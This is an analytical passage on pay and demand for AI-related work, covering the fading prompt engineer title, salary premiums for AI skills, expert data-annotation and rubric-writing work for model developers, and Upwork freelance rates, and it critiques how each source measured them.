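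Demand for AI skills in general kept growing. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), which draws on more than a billion job ads, found that the number of ads asking for at least one AI skill, such as machine learning or prompt engineering, rose by 69 percent from 2024 to 2025, compared with 9 percent for all ads. In the United States, more than a million ads asked for such a skill in 2025, or 2.8 percent of the total. The count does not separate job titles, so it cannot show how many employers still advertise for prompt engineers. It is also weak evidence of demand for prompting as a skill, because prompting was a small part of the total in earlier data. Fortune (2025) reports that prompt engineering ranked fourth among the generative AI skills in 2024 postings, two places below large language modelling, which appeared in only 19,500 postings.

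### 72 postings on LinkedIn

Vu and Oppenlaender tested whether employers treated prompting as a separate occupation. On April 7, 2025, they collected LinkedIn postings from 60 countries for prompt engineers and for four established roles: data analyst, data scientist, data engineer and machine learning engineer. Companies often post the same job in several places, so the researchers removed postings with nearly identical wording. They reported 20,662 remaining postings, of which 72 were for prompt engineers.

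(The paper's counts for the five titles actually add up to 22,608. This is probably the right total, because it fits the paper's statement that removing duplicates cut the original 34,010 postings by a third. Prompt engineers made up about 0.3 percent either way.)

The sample covers only five job titles, so that figure is not their share of the job market, or even of AI jobs. The researchers left out "AI engineer" because employers use it for several different jobs and because its scope now overlaps with prompt engineering. Those are sensible reasons not to use it for comparison, but the study therefore omits the title most likely to have absorbed prompting work. The search would also have missed prompting jobs with differently worded titles.

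Vu and Oppenlaender consider April 2025 a good time for the occupation because language models were already part of everyday work but people still wrote most prompts by hand. They describe their count as a likely peak, but one day of data cannot establish a peak, and searches on Indeed had peaked two years earlier.

To find out what employers wanted, they used a language model to extract the skills from each posting, then grouped skills with similar meanings. Machine learning and AI made up 22.8 percent of the technical skills in the prompt engineer postings, slightly more than in postings for machine learning engineers (21.6 percent). Python, a programming language, came up 33 times in the 72 postings, so many employers expected people to code. Teamwork and communication made up 43.8 percent of the soft skills, compared with about 39 percent in the other roles.

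The paper also concludes that prompt engineers need far more testing skills than the others, because 18.7 percent of their technical skills fell into a group labelled "Agile & Testing". But that figure mostly reflects ads mentioning "prompt engineering" itself, the most common term in the group. It had 47 mentions, compared with three for A/B testing (trying two versions on real users).

Vu and Oppenlaender conclude that prompting is a skill useful across many professions rather than a profession of its own. Their best evidence is that postings for the four established roles mention prompt engineering 285 times, about six times as often as the prompt engineer postings do. That is still only about one mention per 80 postings. All four roles are also data or AI jobs, so the study can't show whether employers want the skill for jobs in marketing or law.

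### Why the title faded

Prompting could earn workers extra pay only while it was both necessary and scarce, and it soon became less necessary and less scarce. Models got better at understanding plain requests. In Entrepreneur's *AI Just Took Over the Hottest Job…in AI*, Microsoft executive Jared Spataro said that newer models are more aware of context and can ask follow-up questions, so users no longer need "the perfect prompt". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2022 that nobody would be doing prompt engineering in five years.

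Software has also taken over much of the trial and error. If someone has already sorted the 200 complaints correctly, a program can have a language model propose dozens of instructions, score each against the correct answers and keep the best. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, write and revise prompts as they work. Agents make a revival of the job title unlikely, but they cannot be why it was already rare in April 2025. Vu and Oppenlaender say that agents became practical for everyday use only late that year.

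Meanwhile, ordinary workers were learning to write prompts. Crouse reports that companies were training employees in all kinds of jobs to use AI rather than hiring prompt engineers. An employee who handles complaints every day already knows what a good answer looks like, while an outside specialist would have to ask. USC's *Taming the Genie* compares the prompt engineer to the internet researcher of about 30 years ago, who knew how to get reliable results from early search engines. That role lost its purpose once most people could search for themselves.

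### The work that remained

Much of the work prompt engineers did is still necessary. In the complaints example, someone has to assemble the test cases, decide which department each complaint belongs to and judge how many errors are acceptable. Engineers call this set of tests an evaluation. The model also needs the right context, such as the customer's order history or the company's refund policy. A program can supply it by searching the company's documents and adding the relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Finally, someone has to connect the model to the company's other software and keep the system running.

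Some of the 72 LinkedIn postings already asked for this kind of work, including retrieval-augmented generation and connecting models to other programs. Employers now hire for it under other titles. Shrivastava mentions machine learning engineer and automation architect. Vu and Oppenlaender note that "AI engineer" and "AI agent engineer" have become more visible since they collected their data, but they cannot say whether these jobs took over prompt engineers' former work.

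The job title "AI engineer" is older than ChatGPT and not much better defined than "prompt engineer" was. Meesters and colleagues analysed 367 Dutch job ads from 2018 to 2021 and found that it could mean someone who built models, someone who built software around them, or both. Most of these jobs require programming, so they don't offer the career without coding that people had heard about in 2023.

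### What job ads pay for AI skills

Prompting might still raise pay as one skill among others in an ordinary job. Most evidence comes from advertised salaries. Lightcast (2025), a company that collects and analyses job ads, found that ads mentioning AI skills offered salaries 28 percent higher than other ads, a difference of nearly $18,000 a year. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2025) used ten million of Lightcast's American ads from 2018 to 2025 and adjusted for several differences between jobs. *What is the Price of a Skill?* (Stephany and Teutloff, 2022) made a similar estimate for freelancers, using hourly rates on a large platform. The table compares these figures with PwC's.

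| Source | Pay premium for AI skills | Differences between jobs that the figure adjusts for |
|---|---|---|
| PwC, job ads in 2025 | 62% | Sector only |
| Lightcast, job ads | 28% | None in the headline comparison |
| Castaneda and colleagues, American job ads at the end of 2025 | Almost 30% | Industry, education, experience, state and date |
| Stephany and Teutloff, American freelancers, 2014–2022 | 21% | Year, type of work and number of past projects |

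PwC calculates its pay gap by comparing the average salary in a sector's job ads that ask for an AI skill with the average in those that don't. This is much cruder than the comparison PwC describes, which is between similar workers, such as two lawyers of whom only one has AI skills.

Differences in the mix of jobs can produce a large premium even if AI skills are worth nothing. Suppose retailers advertise 80 jobs for shop assistants at $35,000 and 20 for software engineers at $120,000, and half of the engineering ads ask for AI skills but offer the same salary as the other half. The AI ads then pay $120,000 on average and the others about $44,000, a premium of 170 percent. PwC found a premium of 118 percent in consumer markets and 16 percent in government, and differences in the mix of jobs may explain much of that gap. The mix can also change quickly. Employment Hero's *AI Skills Now Pay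 34% More in the UK* reports that PwC's premium for Britain rose from 11 to 34 percent in a year. It is hard to believe that the value of AI skills rose that much in that time.

The adjusted premium that Castaneda and colleagues report is more credible, but their pay model does not include occupation, so it would treat a software engineer and an accountant in the same industry as alike if the ads asked for the same education and experience. Only about 36 percent of the ads gave a salary. Castaneda and colleagues also cite British research by Garcia-Lazaro and colleagues, which found a premium of around 9 percent for AI and cybersecurity skills.

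The adjusted premium was 15 to 20 percent before ChatGPT and has risen steadily since, even as the share of ads asking for AI skills grew from 1–1.5 percent to nearly 3.5 percent. This is consistent with prompt engineering becoming a common skill, because "AI skills" is a category of 279 skills, and employers can pay more for the newest and hardest ones while the older ones become ordinary. The premium for the category may therefore stay high even if the premium for each skill eventually fades once the skill is common, as premiums for new work usually do.

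A 2026 survey of companies by the pay data company Payscale suggests that basic AI skills often bring no extra pay. More than 60 percent of the companies had changed their job ads to ask for AI skills, but many were unwilling to pay more for them, according to CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium*.

### The same skill is worth more to some workers

Stephany and Teutloff used 49,884 projects by 25,170 American freelancers to estimate a separate premium for each of 962 skills. For each skill they fitted the equation

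log(hourly rate) = constant + year + type of work + experience + p × (1 if the project needs the skill, 0 if not)

where p is approximately the percentage by which projects needing the skill paid more than comparable projects. The average for 21 AI skills was 21 percent, but the average for all skills was 8 percent, so the advantage of AI skills over a typical skill was 13 points. They also differed widely among themselves. Machine learning had a premium of 40 percent and data analysis 14 percent, while Python had only 8 percent.

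The researchers then asked why some skills pay better than others. As expected, premiums were lower for skills that many workers offered and higher for those that many projects required, but supply and demand explained only 5 percent of the variation. Adding a skill's field and the skills that people combine it with raised this to 46 percent.

Skills paid more if freelancers used them with many different skills, especially if those skills were themselves valuable. When the three most closely related skills paid one percentage point more, the skill itself paid about three quarters of a point more. Stephany and Teutloff calculated the related skills' premiums from projects that did not involve the skill itself, so the result does not simply come from counting the same well-paid projects twice.

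The value of a skill also depended on the freelancer's main field. Software skills were worth seven times as much to freelancers who mainly did marketing as to those who mainly did software, and ten times as much to those in finance and law. An accountant who can offer to automate a client's bookkeeping is rarer than a programmer who can offer another programming language.

If prompting follows the same pattern, it should pay best as an addition to expertise in another field. A lawyer who can build and test a tool for checking contracts has something unusual to sell, while a person who only knows how to write prompts has little to combine the skill with. This is an extrapolation, however. The data end in 2022, when AI skills meant things like machine learning, which take much longer to learn than prompting. Stephany and Teutloff also avoid claiming that combining skills causes higher pay,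 since freelancers who master two fields may be more capable in other ways that clients pay for. (Rates for AI projects since ChatGPT are a separate matter, which the evidence from Upwork addresses more directly.)

### Adding AI skills to a CV at random

Researchers can avoid this kind of selection by inventing applicants and deciding at random which ones have AI skills. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed pairs of fictitious CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, in August and September 2025. Participants had to choose which candidate they would rather interview for a job as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer. The AI skills on the CVs included prompt engineering for all three jobs, so this experiment comes closer than the salary data to testing the value of prompting.

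If nothing distinguished two candidates, each would be chosen half the time. AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by roughly 8 to 15 percentage points. The effect was largest for software engineers, who were chosen about 60 percent of the time if they claimed AI skills without a certificate and about 71 percent of the time if they had a LinkedIn certificate. Graphic designers who claimed AI skills without a certificate gained almost nothing, and 44 percent of the participants judging designers expressed negative views of AI skills, about twice the share among those judging software engineers.

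Certificates generally added little to a candidate's simple claim to have AI skills, although a university certificate helped office assistants with less formal education. AI skills partly offset the penalty that 60-year-old candidates faced compared with 32-year-olds. Participants who often used AI favoured candidates with AI skills more strongly.

The experiment can show that AI skills caused these choices, but the choices were hypothetical and did not involve pay. Comparing two CVs also draws attention to whatever differs between them, while a real employer may have a hundred applicants who differ in dozens of ways. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, funded the study through its AI Economy Institute.

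Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent 1,185 applications to British vacancies and listed advanced AI qualifications on a random selection of the CVs. The qualifications had no statistically significant effect on interview invitations overall, though there were some gains in engineering and marketing. With only about 600 CVs in each group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. The researchers also sent the applications in 2021, before ChatGPT, and to employers who had not asked for AI skills.

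Another British field experiment had a more positive result. Nick Drydakis, an economist at Anglia Ruskin University, sent out applications from fictitious 21-year-old graduates, some of whom mentioned in their cover letters that they had taken a module called "AI in business". According to Carrier Management (2024), these applicants were significantly more likely to get interviews and higher salary offers. A university module may impress employers more than extra lines on a CV, which could explain part of the difference from Firpo and colleagues' result. Because the applicants were fictitious, the experiment measured salary offers rather than earnings.

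None of the three experiments followed workers into a job or covered freelancers. In the one by Stephany and colleagues, participants had to pick one of two candidates, so any gain for one was a loss for the other. If both had listed the same AI skills, each would again have had a 50 percent chance of being picked. Part of the advantage therefore depends on other applicants not listing AI skills, and it will shrink as more of them do.

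## Paid work training and evaluating AI models

Few companies ever hired prompt engineers, but generative AI also created much more new work producing the data that developers use to train and test their models. Data annotator was fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The list ranks jobs by growth, so a small occupation can place high on it. The work used to be mostly simple labelling, but Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that jobs for professionals such as lawyers and engineers became more common throughout 2026.

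### What the workers do

In labelling, a worker marks the pedestrians in a photo or tags a comment as abusive, and the model learns to do the same. Workers also write questions that users might ask, along with ideal replies, as examples for training chatbots. In ranking, a worker reads two of the model's answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

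Chatbots trained on rankings became very good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works. A financial analysis or an advertisement can't be checked in this way, so AI companies began paying professionals to write scoring guides, or rubrics.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can evict her next week. A lawyer might write a rubric that gives five points for the correct notice period, gives three for asking whether she has a written lease, and subtracts four for citing a court case that does not exist. The lawyer only has to write the rubric once, and another AI model can then use it to score thousands of attempts. Training reinforces the attempts that score well.

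Experts also write tests, known as benchmarks, which developers should keep out of the training data. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of realistic professional tasks, OpenAI recruited people with at least four years' experience in their occupation and an average of 14 years. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz to take part.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a former journalist it calls Katya. She had moved into content marketing, lost that work to ChatGPT, and then joined several hundred others on a project writing questions, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took hours, another worker reviewed it, and nobody told her whose model she was training.

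### Who buys the work

The main buyers are AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which usually hire through intermediaries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier (owned by Scale AI), DataAnnotation and micro1. Clients can also hire annotators directly on general freelance platforms such as Upwork.

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. It switched to supplying professionals who could produce training data because so many AI developers asked for them. By late 2025, investors valued it at $10 billion. Mercor charges its clients a fee for each hour of work. Applicants talk to an AI interviewer. Katya also had to install monitoring software before she could start.

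The simpler work often goes abroad. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes how technology companies in richer countries outsource labelling to people in poorer ones, most of whom find it on platforms for very small tasks, such as Microworkers, Appen and Clickworker. These workers are officially independent providers.

### Pay from $7 to $400 an hour

The top rates in the table are recruiters' offers reported by PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg. The Mercor average comes from Data Phoenix's *Mercor raises 350m at 10b valuation*, and the copywriting rate comes from the advertisement that led Katya to Mercor. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The lowest rate comes from *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems find documents and images that help answer expert-level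 questions.

| Workers | Hourly pay | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | Advertised rate, 2026 |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | Advertised rate, 2026 |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | Advertised rate, 2026 |
| Mercor contractors | $85 | Company-wide average, late 2025 |
| Copywriters | From $45 | Advertised rate |
| American data workers | $15 | Median in the union's survey |
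| Annotators for *MRMR* | $7 | Base rate, adjusted by about 10 percent for quality |

The *MRMR* annotators worked on questions in their own academic subjects for pay competitive with what teaching assistants earned at their universities. "Expert" work can therefore pay $7 or $400 an hour, depending on what the expert could earn elsewhere and how many others could do the job.

Some data workers earn much less than any of these rates suggest. In a survey for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), 27 of about 134 respondents earned no more than $100 a month from data work. Some may have worked only a few hours a week, so this figure cannot be converted to an hourly rate.

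### What professionals earn on micro1

Professionals training AI on the platform micro1 earned, on average, about 15 to 25 percent more per hour than they reported earning in their main jobs. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compared the two for more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, converting main-job earnings to an hourly equivalent. This is the most detailed evidence on whether people earn more from training AI than from their usual jobs, which the figures above do not show.

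The premium was very unequal. Workers in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarce credentials earned 35 to 50 percent more than in their main job, while those doing routine tasks earned about the same. Esposito and Zhang put the Gini coefficient of the premium at about 0.38 within each field, where 0 would mean everyone had the same premium and a value close to 1 would mean one person had all of it. For example, four lawyers with premiums of 3, 14, 22 and 41 percent would have a Gini coefficient of 0.38.

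The pay premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for workers' field, credentials and experience. A large gap remained when the researchers also adjusted for how long tasks took, so they attribute it to a shortage of people with the necessary judgment. In law, the best-paid tasks involved interpreting statutes and cases without a clear precedent.

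micro1 sells this labour, and Esposito is its chief economist. The full wage study behind these figures, *The Structured Premium*, was still in preparation when the paper came out in May 2026, so outsiders have had little chance to check the calculations. The company has an obvious interest in showing that its work pays well. micro1 (2026) also tells the public that more than 1,000 lawyers on its platform earn about 20 percent more on average than in traditional law firm roles.

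Even if the figures are accurate, they probably overstate what a typical professional would gain. A surgeon who earns $300 an hour will not sign up for work at $150, so the platform disproportionately attracts people who earn less than that in their main job. Contractors also usually pay for their own holidays and health insurance.

The premium is also hourly, so someone who earns 20 percent more per hour still earns less overall if the platform offers less than about 83 percent as many hours (1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83).

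### Few hours and sudden cancellations

Mercor's figures suggest that most of its contractors work very little. In late 2025, Data Phoenix reported that the company was paying about $1.5 million a day to some 30,000 contractors. That is $50 each, which at $85 an hour buys 35 minutes of work a day, or about four hours a week. (If $85 is an average of the rates on offer and most of the hours went to cheaper workers, the true number of hours is higher.)

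The average Mercor contractor therefore received about $350 a week. The typical American data worker in the union's survey, with 29 paid hours at $15 an hour, would earn $435. Many Mercor contractors have other jobs, so they are not necessarily poorer, but a high hourly rate is an unreliable guide to income.

Mercor now puts its payouts at $4 million a day and its network at more than five million experts. That averages about 80 cents a day per expert, so most of them cannot be working at any given time. Scale AI similarly claims more than 700,000 graduates. The size of these networks is a poor guide to how many people the industry employs. About 30,000 people work through Mercor in a given week, which is a more useful count but covers only one company.

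Projects can also end without notice. Two days after Katya began work, managers paused her project, and a few days later they cancelled it. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Mercor later offered her a different project, with an introductory meeting on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. In an essay that Longreads recommended, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes that she went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible".

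Companies can cut pay by cancelling contracts. Wilkins writes in *Short Changed* that Mercor ended thousands of contracts in late 2025 and restarted the work at much lower rates. A contractor can refuse the new rate, but has little to bargain with if thousands of others are waiting for work.

Lower-paid workers lose income while waiting for tasks. Two thirds of respondents to the Communications Workers of America survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers with nothing to do, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for this time. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight unpaid earns less than $12 an hour overall. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23 percent had health insurance from their employer. The results may not represent all American data workers, because the union campaigns for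 these workers and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

In 2024 and 2025, contractors sued Scale AI and Surge in California, accusing the companies of misclassifying them as self-employed. The distinction affects pay because employees have a right to a minimum wage and overtime, while contractors go unpaid for idle hours.

### Does the work train its own replacement?

In the union's survey, 52 percent of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace their own. These are beliefs, not measured job losses, but a sound economic argument supports them. A lawyer is paid once for a rubric that the developer can use indefinitely. If lawyers lose work to the resulting model, they all bear the loss, but only the one who wrote the rubric gets the fee. Refusing the job does not protect her, because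 the developer can hire someone else. As with the writers who all adopt AI, each person can be better off accepting even if the group ends up worse off.

AI is also taking over parts of the training work. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a method that uses an AI model's labels for some items and pays experts to label others, while keeping the overall error below a chosen limit. The *MRMR* annotators started from an explanation written by an AI model and judged whether the answer was right. They spent about ten minutes on each question and earned less than $1.20 in base pay per question.

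The main argument on the other side is that better models need harder tests. Esposito and Zhang describe how useful a test question is with the formula

usefulness = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z is a number from 0 to 1 for how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability are equal. A question that every model gets right cannot show which is better, and neither can one that every model gets wrong. As c rises, old questions lose their value and someone has to write harder ones. AI systems surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a well-known language test, within 18 months of its release.

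Benchmarks also hardly cover many fields. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to official descriptions of American jobs and found that only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions. The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Mercor sells this kind of expertise, and its map leaves out private benchmarks and those that models have already mastered.

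However, filling these gaps would not keep many people busy for long. The map counts about 17,900 tasks without coverage. If experts wrote five questions for each task and spent ten hours per question, the work would take around 890,000 hours. At $4 million a day and $85 an hour, Mercor's contractors work about 47,000 hours a day, so they could finish in under three weeks. Lasting demand would have to come from replacing old tests and, above all, from training data, which developers use in much larger amounts.

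In *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue that such demand will never disappear. They treat the ability of AI systems to do useful work as a stock that wears out, because laws, products and customers' needs change. A rubric for eviction questions is wrong once the notice period changes. People have to keep replacing what is lost, and in the long run the share of all workers who do this is

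s = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

where δ is the fraction of AI capability lost each year, γ is the percentage by which the economy's productivity rises when capability rises by one percent, α is the weight of capital in production, and r is the interest rate used to value future gains. With δ = 0.15, γ = 0.05, α = 0.35 and r = 0.04, the share is 5.7 percent. Ansari and colleagues drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values and got an average of 5.85 percent.

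In the United States, this would be roughly ten million people, although the definition includes employees who audit AI systems or handle exceptions for their own company. The result depends heavily on γ, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. In this example, the share rises from 2.4 percent when γ is 0.02 to 8.9 percent when γ is 0.08, the ends of their range.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes only human labour can restore lost capability, which guarantees its conclusion that people will always be needed. If AI could also do this work, companies would use people or AI, whichever was cheaper, as they do for routine tasks in the model of Autor, Levy and Murnane. Two of the paper's authors also have a stake in the answer, since Ansari is micro1's founder and chief executive and Esposito is its chief economist.

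Permanent demand would not guarantee high pay either. In the basic version of the model, workers can move freely between AI training and other jobs, so both pay the same. Pay premiums appear only in an extended version, where some tasks need skills that few people have.

Demand is still growing. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Mercor's clients spent $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 70 percent more than in all of 2025. Some of this growth may have come from customers that Scale AI reportedly lost after Meta invested in it. Spending figures also don't show whether the same people keep getting work or new ones replace them as AI developers move on to other fields.

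Fewer people may be able to do this work as developers need harder tests. Esposito and Zhang argue that 10,000 less expert evaluators cannot replace 100 highly expert ones, because the less expert group mostly writes questions that the best models can already answer. If so, as models improve, developers may keep offering work to specialists in unsettled areas of law long after they stop hiring competent general lawyers.

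## What AI-related projects pay on Upwork

Businesses that don't train their own models also pay freelancers for AI-related work, and many look for them on Upwork. They may want a website chatbot, a video made with an image generator, or automated invoicing. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025) reported that freelancers doing AI-related work earned over 40 percent more per hour, on average, than freelancers doing other work. In July 2026, Upwork (2026) put the difference at 34 percent.

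Both figures are raw premiums that compare everyone who does AI work with everyone else, so the mix of jobs can distort them, as it can in PwC's comparison of job ads. Suppose developers earn $60 an hour and writers $20, whether or not a project involves AI. If development makes up 70 percent of AI jobs but 50 percent of other jobs, AI work pays $48 an hour on average and other work pays $40, a 20 percent premium that comes entirely from the mix of jobs.

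Experience can have the same effect. Kelly Monahan, then the head of Upwork's research institute, said that the growth in freelancers' earnings from AI jobs typically went to people already experienced in the field. Her examples in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* were machine learning experts and graphic designers who had added generative AI to their existing work. Some of them could probably charge more than average before they used generative AI.

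The drop from 40 to 34 percent could have happened without pay falling for any kind of AI work. In the example, if development's share of AI jobs slips from 70 to 60 percent, AI work averages $44 an hour and the premium halves to 10 percent, even though no one's rate changes. AI work on Upwork has spread beyond programming. Chin and colleagues found that building chatbots and machine learning models fell from 21.8 percent of the tasks in AI-related posts in 2023 to 17.8 percent in 2025. The average would also fall if AI skills became less scarce and clients paid a smaller premium for them, and the two published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

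Upwork also reported that sales in its prompt engineering category grew by 52 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2025, about twice as fast as AI-related work overall, even though employers advertised very few jobs with that title. Companies may have decided that prompting did not justify a salary and bought it from freelancers as small projects instead. Upwork did not publish the category's size, so the growth rate does not show how much work there was.

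### Which AI work became more valuable

The 2026 figures differ sharply by type of work. The table combines the figures in Upwork's press release with one from HRD's *Stop hiring AI operators. Start hiring AI orchestrators instead*, an interview with Jennifer Brett, Monahan's successor.

| Kind of AI work | Change in volume over a year | Change in earnings over a year | What "earnings" measures |
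|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI and creative production | +90% (contract starts) | −13% | Earnings per contract |
| AI-augmented professional services | +72% | +22% | Not stated |
| More complex AI work | Not stated | +45% | Not stated |
| Simple tasks, such as drafting a social media post | Growing | −28% | Not stated |

Freelancers in creative production together earned about 65 percent more, because the number of contracts rose 90 percent while pay per contract fell 13 percent (1.90 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65). Upwork did not report how many freelancers shared that money, so it is unclear whether a typical freelancer gained. If twice as many freelancers did this work, their average earnings from it fell by about 17 percent.

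The lower average also doesn't mean that clients paid less for the same job. Suppose freelancers completed 100 contracts at $500 each last year, and this year they complete another 100 at $500, plus 90 smaller ones at about $363. The average falls 13 percent to $435, even though the original kind of contract still pays $500. Upwork suggests that simple AI work may become less lucrative as it grows. That is plausible, since image generators let many more people offer passable illustrations, but many small orders would lower the average in the same way.

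"AI-augmented professional services" means experts in an established field, such as accountants, who use AI in their work. The 22 percent rise is most naturally read as earnings per contract, because the release uses that measure for creative work. In that case, total pay for this work more than doubled (1.72 × 1.22 ≈ 2.10). If the figure instead refers to total earnings, pay per contract fell by 29 percent (1.22 / 1.72 ≈ 0.71), which is worse than in creative production. It could also be an hourly figure. Upwork's claim that expert work is gaining value while simple work is losing it depends heavily on which reading is right.

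The 45 percent rise has the same problem. The press release applies it to freelancers "doing more complex work with AI", but doesn't specify whether they charged more per hour, worked longer or won larger contracts. Brett calls these people AI orchestrators, a term from her own team that she doesn't expect to become a job title. Her example is someone who decides where a marketing team should use AI and where it should use staff, from first ideas to publication.

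### What clients offer for an AI project

The study by Chin and colleagues, which OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, allows a closer comparison. It uses Upwork's job posts up to April 2026 and counts a post as AI-related if the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or wants someone to improve AI output. A language model labels each post based on its title, description, required skills and category, which catches posts that a keyword search would miss.

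The AI-related label can include work that doesn't involve AI. The model sorts AI-related posts into eight groups, one of which is "Non-AI Work Supporting AI Companies or Projects", so a designer who makes a brochure for an AI start-up may count as doing AI-related work. Upwork's survey of freelancers suggests that the other posts include a lot of work done with AI, even though the clients don't mention it. The study therefore compares what clients request, and cannot compare freelancers who use AI with those who don't.

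For hourly work, clients on Upwork give a range of rates, and Chin and colleagues used the midpoint. A post offering $30 to $50 an hour counts as $40. They first compared simple averages, then fitted an equation that accounts for the kind of work and the date:

log(budget or rate) = month of posting + kind of work + b × (1 if AI-related, 0 if not)

For example, b = 0.42 means an adjusted premium of 52 percent. "Kind of work" means an Upwork subcategory, such as video and animation or bookkeeping. For hourly contracts that led to a hire, the researchers also compared the hours freelancers recorded in the first 90 days.

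| Measure | Raw difference between AI-related and other posts | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price budget | about 70% | about 52% |
| Posted hourly rate | about 9% | about 1.5% |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days | – | about 41% |

For the same kind of work, clients offer only 1.5 percent more per hour when a project is AI-related, but they buy 41 percent more hours over the first 90 days. A freelancer on an hourly contract who earned roughly the posted rate would therefore make about 43 percent more money in that period.

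The larger fixed-price budgets probably also reflect larger projects. Upwork's data contain no hours for these projects, but if fixed-price AI projects also took 41 percent more hours, the budget per hour would be only about 8 percent higher (1.52 / 1.41 ≈ 1.08). This calculation is rough because clients may use fixed prices for different kinds of projects than they pay for by the hour, and work after the first 90 days is not counted.

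(The raw and adjusted columns also use different kinds of average. The raw figures compare ordinary means, which a few very large budgets can pull up. The adjusted figures use logarithms, which reduce their influence. Some of the drop from 70 to 52 percent may come from this change and not from comparing similar work.)

Chin and colleagues suggest that AI encourages clients to be more ambitious. A client who can see ten versions of an advertisement for the price of two may order ten and pay someone to refine the best. They compare this to the rebound effect in energy, where more efficient engines can lead people to burn more coal. PYMNTS reports that clients also hire freelancers to finish or repair AI-generated work, such as by turning code into a working website or correcting translations.

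Another possible explanation is that large projects are more likely to receive the AI label. A client with a $5,000 project tends to write a longer description than one with a $100 project, and a longer description is more likely to mention AI. Large companies may also be more interested in AI and more likely to buy big projects. The equation does not include client size or post length, and Chin and colleagues say that their comparisons do not show the effect of AI on budgets.

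### Why one premium is 34 percent and another 1.5

Upwork's headline premium and the study's adjusted one come from the same platform in the same year, and both may be correct.

Part of the difference comes from the mix of work, as in the example of developers and writers. Adjusting for the kind of work and the month cuts the premium in posted rates from 9 to 1.5 percent. But this doesn't explain the larger gap, between 34 and 9 percent, because neither figure is adjusted. The most important difference between them is that the 34 percent refers to what freelancers earned and the 9 percent to what clients offered.

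A posted rate is only an opening offer. Suppose two clients each offer $30 to $50 an hour. One needs a chatbot and hires an experienced developer at $50, while the other needs an ordinary website and hires someone at $38. The posted rates show no premium for the chatbot work, but the chatbot developer earns 32 percent more. If that developer would also have charged $50 for the website, the difference comes from experience, and a beginner who took up chatbots would not earn it.

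The two figures are also based on different data. The posted-rate comparison covers job posts, including those that never led to a hire, and leaves out the top 1 percent of rates, while the headline figure covers freelancers with earnings. Upwork has not published how much each difference contributes to the gap. To remove the effects of the mix of work and lasting differences in experience, it would need to report the same freelancers' hourly pay on AI-related and other projects in the same kind of work.

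The adjusted premium of 1.5 percent mostly reflects fields that contain both AI-related and other work, such as illustration with and without an image generator. Upwork has separate subcategories for "AI & Machine Learning" and "AI Apps & Integration", where nearly every post should count as AI-related. Because these subcategories have hardly any other posts for comparison, they contribute very little to the estimate. A machine learning engineer may well earn far more than the average programmer without affecting the adjusted premium.

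This also helps explain why Stephany and Teutloff found a 21 percent premium for AI skills among freelancers before ChatGPT, after accounting for the type of work. They measured scarce technical skills such as machine learning, while most kinds of freelancer can now find an AI-related post in their own field.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide for an illustrator deciding whether to take AI-related illustration jobs. Clients will offer her about the same hourly rate as for other illustration jobs. The raw figure is more relevant to a writer considering moving into AI development, but only if he can become as good as the people already doing it.

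Three of the study's authors work at OpenAI and three at Upwork. Both companies gain if the public believes that AI work pays well. OpenAI sells AI tools, and Upwork took in $186 million in revenue on $914 million of sales in the third quarter of 2026. When reporting those results, Upwork chief executive Hayden Brown told investors that clients increasingly turn to the company for help using AI. The study's data are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

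The companies' interest in the findings shows more in what they emphasize than in the results. Neither company is likely to have invented a near-zero hourly premium. The introduction to *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's announcement of the study, however, mentions larger budgets but not hourly rates, and Upwork's press release includes the 34 percent in its first key finding.

### Which work clients do themselves

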